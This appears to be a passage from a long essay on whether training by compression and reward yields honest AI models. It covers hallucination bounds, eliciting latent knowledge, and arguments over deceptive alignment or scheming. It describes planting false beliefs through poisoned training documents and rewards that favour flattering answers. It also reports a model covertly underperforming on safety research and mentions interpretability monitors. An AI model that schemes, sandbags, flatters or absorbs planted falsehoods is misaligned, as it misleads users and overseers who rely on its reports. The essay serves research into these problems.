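$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

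where $s$ is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, $E$ the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, $N$ the number of training statements and $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration. Here $s = 0.2$, $E = 364$ and $N = 10^8$, which gives at least 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated learner achieves at most about 20.1%, so the bound is nearly tight.

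Log loss pushes a model towards small $\delta$. If the model gives too little total probability to some group of statements, scaling up the probabilities of that group lowers the loss. Training should find this adjustment because it is simple. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid errors and have a short description, but it would predict birthdays in text very poorly.

The theorem doesn't apply to every kind of fact. Most published articles are mentioned several times, so it doesn't explain why models have often invented references. It also doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a rule determines the answers to new problems.

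The predictor in the example makes no mistake. It could correctly give a probability of 1/365 that a stranger was born on 7 March. The falsehood appears only when someone samples a date from its predictions and treats that date as an assertion. A developer can prevent this by training the model to abstain when no answer is likely, which is why Kalai and colleagues say that these errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining.

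*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that later training often fails to fix the problem because of how people score models. It examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess with a 1/365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The paper proposes telling the model in the question that it loses $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises its expected score only if it is more than $t$ confident. With $t = 0.9$, it loses 9 points for a wrong answer.

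### Facts that do not fit in the model

A model can also fail on facts it has seen many times. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, explain this with a two-part code. If the model has room for only $C$ bits, the best compressor uses them for whatever shortens the encoded data most. It captures grammar first, because every sentence uses it, then common facts, then rarer ones. The model leaves out facts that don't fit, so the encoded data must include them in full each time they occur.

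For facts alone, they treat this as an optimization problem. Fact $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$, the model stores $m_i$ bits about it, and the extra loss falls exponentially with $m_i$:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_i p_i\, a\, b^{-m_i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i m_i \le C.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every fact, the solution is $m_i = \log_b(p_i/p_0)$ for facts more frequent than some threshold $p_0$, and $m_i = 0$ for all others. With $b = 2$, a fact that is twice as frequent gets one more bit. A larger model has a lower threshold.

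Pan and colleagues tested this on artificial facts about individuals, some of whom appeared much more often than others. A model with 7.2 million parameters always failed on facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however long it trained. A fact that occurs about that often would easily be worth storing if there were room, because knowing a birthday, for example, saves 8.5 bits per occurrence, or over 4,300 bits after 508 occurrences. The model left out the rarer facts because more frequent ones had already filled the available space.

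They found a similar cutoff in models trained on web text and tested on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity. Small models failed on the rarer facts even after sufficient training, and larger models could answer more of them. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) proves a lower bound on such errors for facts without any pattern, and distinguishes them from errors about facts missing from the training data. Neither paper claims that limited memory explains all hallucinations.

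The optimization problem contains no term for whether a statement is true. If a misconception appears 10,000 times in the training text and its correction 400 times, a model with a threshold of 508 occurrences would store the misconception and leave out the correction.

### From TruthfulQA to current models

TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, found that the language models it tested repeated common human misconceptions, which it called "imitative falsehoods". Developers have since reduced such errors by training models further on human feedback. People can therefore correct popular misconceptions they know about, but the improvement comes from the feedback and not from better compression of the original text.

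*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) examined whether models track what is true or what sounds true. It showed a model examples of obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested it on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had picked up on plausibility instead of truth would do badly on this test. As pretraining continued, models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility, so more training did not steadily improve their ability to tell the two apart.

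Current models are also easy to mislead through their training data. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. With enough of these documents, the models gave the planted answer to 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. In a game where decisions depended on the same facts, choices that matched the planted answer increased by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The false documents could still influence a model's decisions even when it answered the direct question correctly.

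In a test based on real misinformation about bushfires, false posts had inflated the number of people arrested for arson. Some models trained on these posts did not repeat the inflated number but still said that people had been arrested for arson. Misleading wording led models to say this even when the number in the training text stayed at 24. Checking only a model's answers about the number would have missed the false story it had learned.

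## Whether compression favours honest answers

A system can represent the truth and still answer falsely, so the sixth premise also needs a reason to expect honesty. Log loss does reward one kind. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70%, and her penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability she announced for whatever happens. If she announces a probability $q$ of rain, she expects a penalty of

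$$-0.7\log_2 q - 0.3\log_2(1-q).$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.88 bits. Announcing 90% would raise it to 1.10 bits. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating one's real probability is always optimal. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were 1 minus the probability announced for the actual outcome, her expected penalty would be $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest if she claims that rain is certain.

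Language models are trained to predict the next word, so log loss rewards honest probabilities about which word comes next, not about which facts are true. In the transcript of a police interview, for example, a detective might ask a suspect where he was on the night of a theft. Even if a model assigns a probability close to 1 to the suspect's guilt, it should give "at home" a high probability, because guilty suspects say that too.

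One could apply log loss to facts instead, but someone has to supply the facts. If people label the training data, the loss measures how well a system predicts their labels. A system that predicts labels gets the same score as one that reports facts when the labellers are right, but a better score when they are fooled.

### Translator or simulator

Paul Christiano examined this choice in 2021, using an imaginary system that watches a few days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. Human labellers produce the training answers by watching the later footage. Suppose the system's world model predicts that someone will blackmail Alice off camera. A direct translator would put that prediction into words. A human simulator would work out what the labellers would answer, which would not include the blackmail.

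Christiano supposed that the world model takes perhaps a trillion bits to describe, that the translator adds 10,000 bits, and that the simulator adds only 1,000. A simplicity prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight with each extra bit, then favours the simulator by $2^{9{,}000}$ to 1. The size of the world model makes no difference, because both need it.

The simulator is shorter because a world model that predicts people already describes how they use language. The simulator can pass a question to a modelled person as a string of characters and copy the reply. The translator needs its own dictionary between the world model and English, even though the modelled people have something equivalent in their heads.

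In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, thinks it is plausible but not guaranteed that the translator could reuse people's dictionary. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, the dictionary may be hard to find. If it represents their reasoning more directly, the translator might copy their mistakes as well.

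These bit counts are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. But even a difference of 20 bits would be enough for the argument.

### Making the translator pay for itself

Christiano's proposed repair is a model with two answering parts, or heads, one a translator and the other a simulator. The prior specifies it in two stages:

1. Describe half of the world model, leaving out the people, together with both heads. This takes $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits.
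2. Fill in the other half, including the people, on the condition that both heads agree on every training question.

The condition reduces the number of bits needed for the second stage. Suppose we fill in the people at random, repeatedly, until the heads agree. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ possible versions of the people uses language correctly, the description needs 10,000 fewer bits because the condition already picks out those versions. The second stage then takes $N/2 - 10{,}000$ bits, and the total is $N + 1{,}000$ bits, the same as for the simulator alone.

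This removes the bias towards the simulator without creating one towards the translator. To break the tie, Christiano suggested adding a slower, more careful labelling process, which would find questions that the ordinary labellers get wrong. Simulating the ordinary labellers would then no longer fit the data, but simulating the careful ones would, so the plan also requires simulating the careful labellers to be more complex than translating.

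Hubinger found that the free condition in the second stage can help other models more than the intended one. A simulator could replace "both heads agree" with "the second half of every training video follows from the first half". This condition takes few bits to state but determines much of the world model, so the simulator no longer needs to specify that part separately. The intended model could add the same condition. However, if the videos already determine how people use language, also requiring agreement may save almost no further bits, which would not offset the 10,000 bits the translator needs.

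One fix is to impose the condition on all possible inputs, so that it contains no information about the training data. But people would answer some questions wrongly, so the heads should not agree on everything, and the condition has to be limited to questions that the modelled people should understand. This limit allows what Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains". If the second stage fills in a model of people who understand nothing, the condition never applies, so it can't save the bits that the translator needs. Hubinger considers this basically fatal to that version, unless someone can define a set of basic questions without referring to the model of people.

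The second stage can also save bits by filling in people who avoid complicated situations. For example, if they never choose to live for a million years, there is no need to describe what they would do at that age. Hubinger devised a modified procedure that reduces the savings from such shortcuts, but it doesn't rule them all out. He also points out that dividing the world model between the stages may itself take bits. A network that can grow, with a penalty proportional to its size, might avoid this.

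### Wrong labels outweigh any prior

Suppose someone solves these problems and finds a prior that favours the translator by 9,000 bits. If 1 training label in 1,000 is wrong in a way that the simulator predicts, each wrong label might take 10 more bits to encode under the translator than under the simulator. This averages 0.01 bits per answer, so the translator's advantage is gone after 900,000 answers. Each further million answers favours the simulator by 10,000 bits.

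Only predictable errors have this effect. Christiano gives the example of a labeller who counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden from view. If the system can't detect that chair either, the wrong label doesn't push it towards simulating the labeller. Training data therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the system can't identify the errors.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to get close to this. Training could penalize an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and a second AI could point out possible mistakes to the labellers. Developers could also recheck or discard the few examples that most push the system towards simulating. A system that learned to translate from 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues consider the labels an easier problem than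 the prior, because a system may learn to simulate even when every label is right.

### Penalizing the simulator

Their report uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and a reporter answers questions using the predictor's internal state. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, a translator reports the theft and a simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

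In this version the reporter may have to model people from scratch, which removes the simulator's main advantage in Christiano's earlier comparison. A penalty on complexity might then favour the translator, because it needs only a dictionary while the simulator needs a model of human reasoning. But the size of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as quantum fields, the translator may have to work up through atoms, molecules and solid objects to identify a diamond. The simulator's only input is the predicted video, so its size doesn't depend on how the predictor represents the world.

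A penalty on computation has a better chance of favouring honest answers. The predictor has already worked out what happens in the vault, and the translator can reuse that work, while the simulator has to infer it again from the video, as a person would. However, if the training questions are easy, the simulator's inference takes a fixed amount of computation, while the translator may have to search through a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables. The training data would need questions on which better inference improves the answers and the translator can provide it with little computation. A question about an encrypted message would be hard enough, but perhaps neither reporter could answer it.

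One could also penalize reporters for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor normally computes that the diamond is gone before it computes what the camera will show, so a translator can use earlier variables. This fails if a thief first disables the camera perfectly and then decides whether to steal. The predictor can then determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can determine whether it is. A reporter penalized for using late variables would answer that the diamond is safe.

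Another idea is to penalize reporters during training if they work with many predictors, since a translator works only with its own predictor, while a simulator works with any predictor that produces videos. But a simulator can check that the predictor is the expected one and give nonsense answers otherwise. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as it might if it consisted of a few laws of physics.

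Finally, people could compare answers across situations. If two attempted thefts are nearly identical but only one is visible on camera, a reporter that mentions only the visible one looks suspicious. To pass such checks, a dishonest reporter has to invent a consistent false story, which may take more computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues suspect such a story always exists, since otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. They also suspect it would sometimes be quick to find. They call this argument "very far from watertight", and think some consistency check might still let the translator use far less computation than a dishonest reporter. They leave open whether penalizing computation could work with a well-chosen set of training questions.

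These counterexamples are all worst cases. They show that a penalty could fail for some possible predictor, but not that it would fail for a real one. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works in every case.

In early 2022 his organization offered prizes for new ideas. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes. The organization had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, including these:

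| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI work out the predictor's internal state | The reporter can hide a code in answers that people can't check, for instance about the far side of the Moon |
| Require similar internal states to produce similar answers | The predictor may store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
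| Compress the internal state so that it still answers questions but no longer reveals what people will believe | The best compression may be to simulate people and store only their conclusions |
| Start with a simple predictor and adjust the reporter as the predictor improves | The predictor may adopt a new way of representing the world, for which simulating is cheaper than a second dictionary |

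A recent theorem explains why so many of these proposals involve examining the system's internals. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that if feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour, no training strategy is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback during training. A translator and a simulator that give the same answers in training receive the same feedback. The theorem doesn't rule out strategies that usually work, and it doesn't cover feedback that also depends on the agent's internals.

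### Are deceptive models simpler?

A human simulator answers falsely only because it copies people's judgments. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, behaves well in training because this helps it pursue some other goal later. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger distinguishes the two with the example of a language model that can write a correct program but repeats a bug it has often seen in human code. Repeating the bug is dishonest in his sense, but it isn't scheming.

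He argues that training may favour schemers because they are simpler. The argument applies if training always ends up at the simplest model that fits the data, whatever route it takes. In his simplified analysis, a model's description consists of a world model, a procedure for finding good actions, and a goal. All capable models share the first two. A model that aims to be honest and helpful needs that particular goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training serves nearly all of them. Training can therefore end up with whichever of these goals has the shortest description.

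Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates how many parameters this could save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts like honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to know what its trainers are looking for. The honest model needs extra parameters only to point to that concept as its goal. Picking one of $2^{50}$ concepts takes 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, this is one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity, and Carlsmith concludes that the advantage may be very small.

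Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, 50 bits favours the schemer by about $10^{15}$ to 1. But such a prior also penalizes everything else a schemer needs. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to reason about when to play along and when to stop, which may take extra parameters. If this adds more than 50 bits to the description, the honest model is simpler.

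A strict preference for simple goals also implies that, if the shortest long-term goal were to maximize the amount of hydrogen in the universe, training on a game about gold coins should produce a model with that goal. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because he suspects that the route training takes makes a difference.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the whole approach. They mainly criticize the related counting argument, that schemers are likely because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalize. Yet one network generalized from 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers, even though only a tiny fraction of the functions that fit those examples are right on even half of the other problems.

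They make a similar objection to the simplicity argument. A network that gives the same answer to every problem outside its training set seems simpler than one that can add, but training does not produce it. This comparison is weaker. Such a network would have to store the 992 training answers, which takes about 14,000 bits, while a program for addition might take a few hundred, so a preference for short descriptions correctly predicts that the network learns to add. A schemer can work out its training answers instead of storing them, so the fact that training does not produce the memorizing network is not evidence against a schemer.

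Several commenters reply to the counting argument that a simple rule corresponds to many more networks than a complicated one, because it leaves many parameters free to take any value. If one counts networks instead of functions, the argument no longer predicts that networks fail to generalize. The number of possible goals alone also no longer implies that schemers are likely, since that depends on how much weight training gives to each goal.

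Belrose and Pope also point out that real networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in training. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The evidence they cite comes from networks that did not plan ahead, so it only weakly supports such a low figure.

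Penalizing computation might help here too. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's argument, describes deceptive models as simpler than honest ones but needing more computation. According to the summary, a strong penalty would probably make models less capable, so developers would be unlikely to use it.

### Separating claims from facts

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI changes what the system predicts by recording most text as claims that somebody made. "Author A wrote that the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is flat" therefore have different forms, and one can ask for the probability of either. The training data also include some statements marked as facts, such as verified measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running programs.

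The system treats the truth of an unverified statement as a hidden variable. When someone has claimed X, Bengio and colleagues require "X is true" to be among the possible explanations for the claim. A component called the Explainer proposes others, for instance that the author was joking or trying to sell something. The Predictor then assigns each explanation a probability. The 2026 version of the proposal includes a formal result that, under the paper's assumptions, these probabilities approach the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule.

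The probabilities should also be consistent with one another. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests ordinary language models for this property, explains that Scientist AI's training penalizes inconsistencies. By the law of total probability, a statement's probability must equal the average of its probabilities under the possible explanations, weighted by how likely each explanation is. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance that a bridge is closed, an 80% chance that a train is late if the bridge is closed, and a 10% chance that the train is late if the bridge is open. The probability of a late train should then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. If the system answers 50% when asked directly, its answer depends on how the question is put.

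This design avoids the problem with the police interview, because a question about the theft is no longer a question about what the suspect will say. Whether it rules out the human simulator is less clear. For unverified claims, no label shows whether "X is true" has the right value. The variable is useful because it helps to explain what people wrote, and "most people would accept X" might explain that just as well. Verified facts help to fix the variable's meaning, but they come from cases that people can check, like the easy questions in Christiano's example. A variable that tracks what people accept can also satisfy the law of total probability.

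Even the exact posterior may give a false statement a high probability if the prior favours it or if the sources share a mistake.

### When reward replaces code length

Most of these arguments ask which system gives the shortest description of a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning, which developers apply to assistants after pretraining, raises reward instead. To keep the model from changing too much, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained probabilities. Belrose and Pope describe this as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the pretrained model is the prior and the reward acts as evidence. If $P(y)$ is the pretrained probability of an output $y$ and $r(y)$ its reward, the best possible result of training is

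$$Q(y) \propto P(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Suppose the pretrained model gives an honest answer 1,000 times the probability of a flattering one, an advantage of about 10 bits. If evaluators score the flattering answer one point higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward multiplies its relative probability by $e^{10}$, which is about 22,000, or 14.4 bits. The flattering answer then ends up 22 times as likely as the honest one. Rewards can therefore cancel any initial preference for honesty that comes from compression. They can also strengthen it if evaluators can recognize honest answers and score them higher.

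OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that this tendency grew during reinforcement learning.

Instead of relying on a model's answers, researchers can try to read its internal state directly. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is building monitors on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such a tool is an attempt to build the direct translator separately from the model. If people train it by choosing the descriptions that seem right to them, it too could learn to produce what they expect to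 read.
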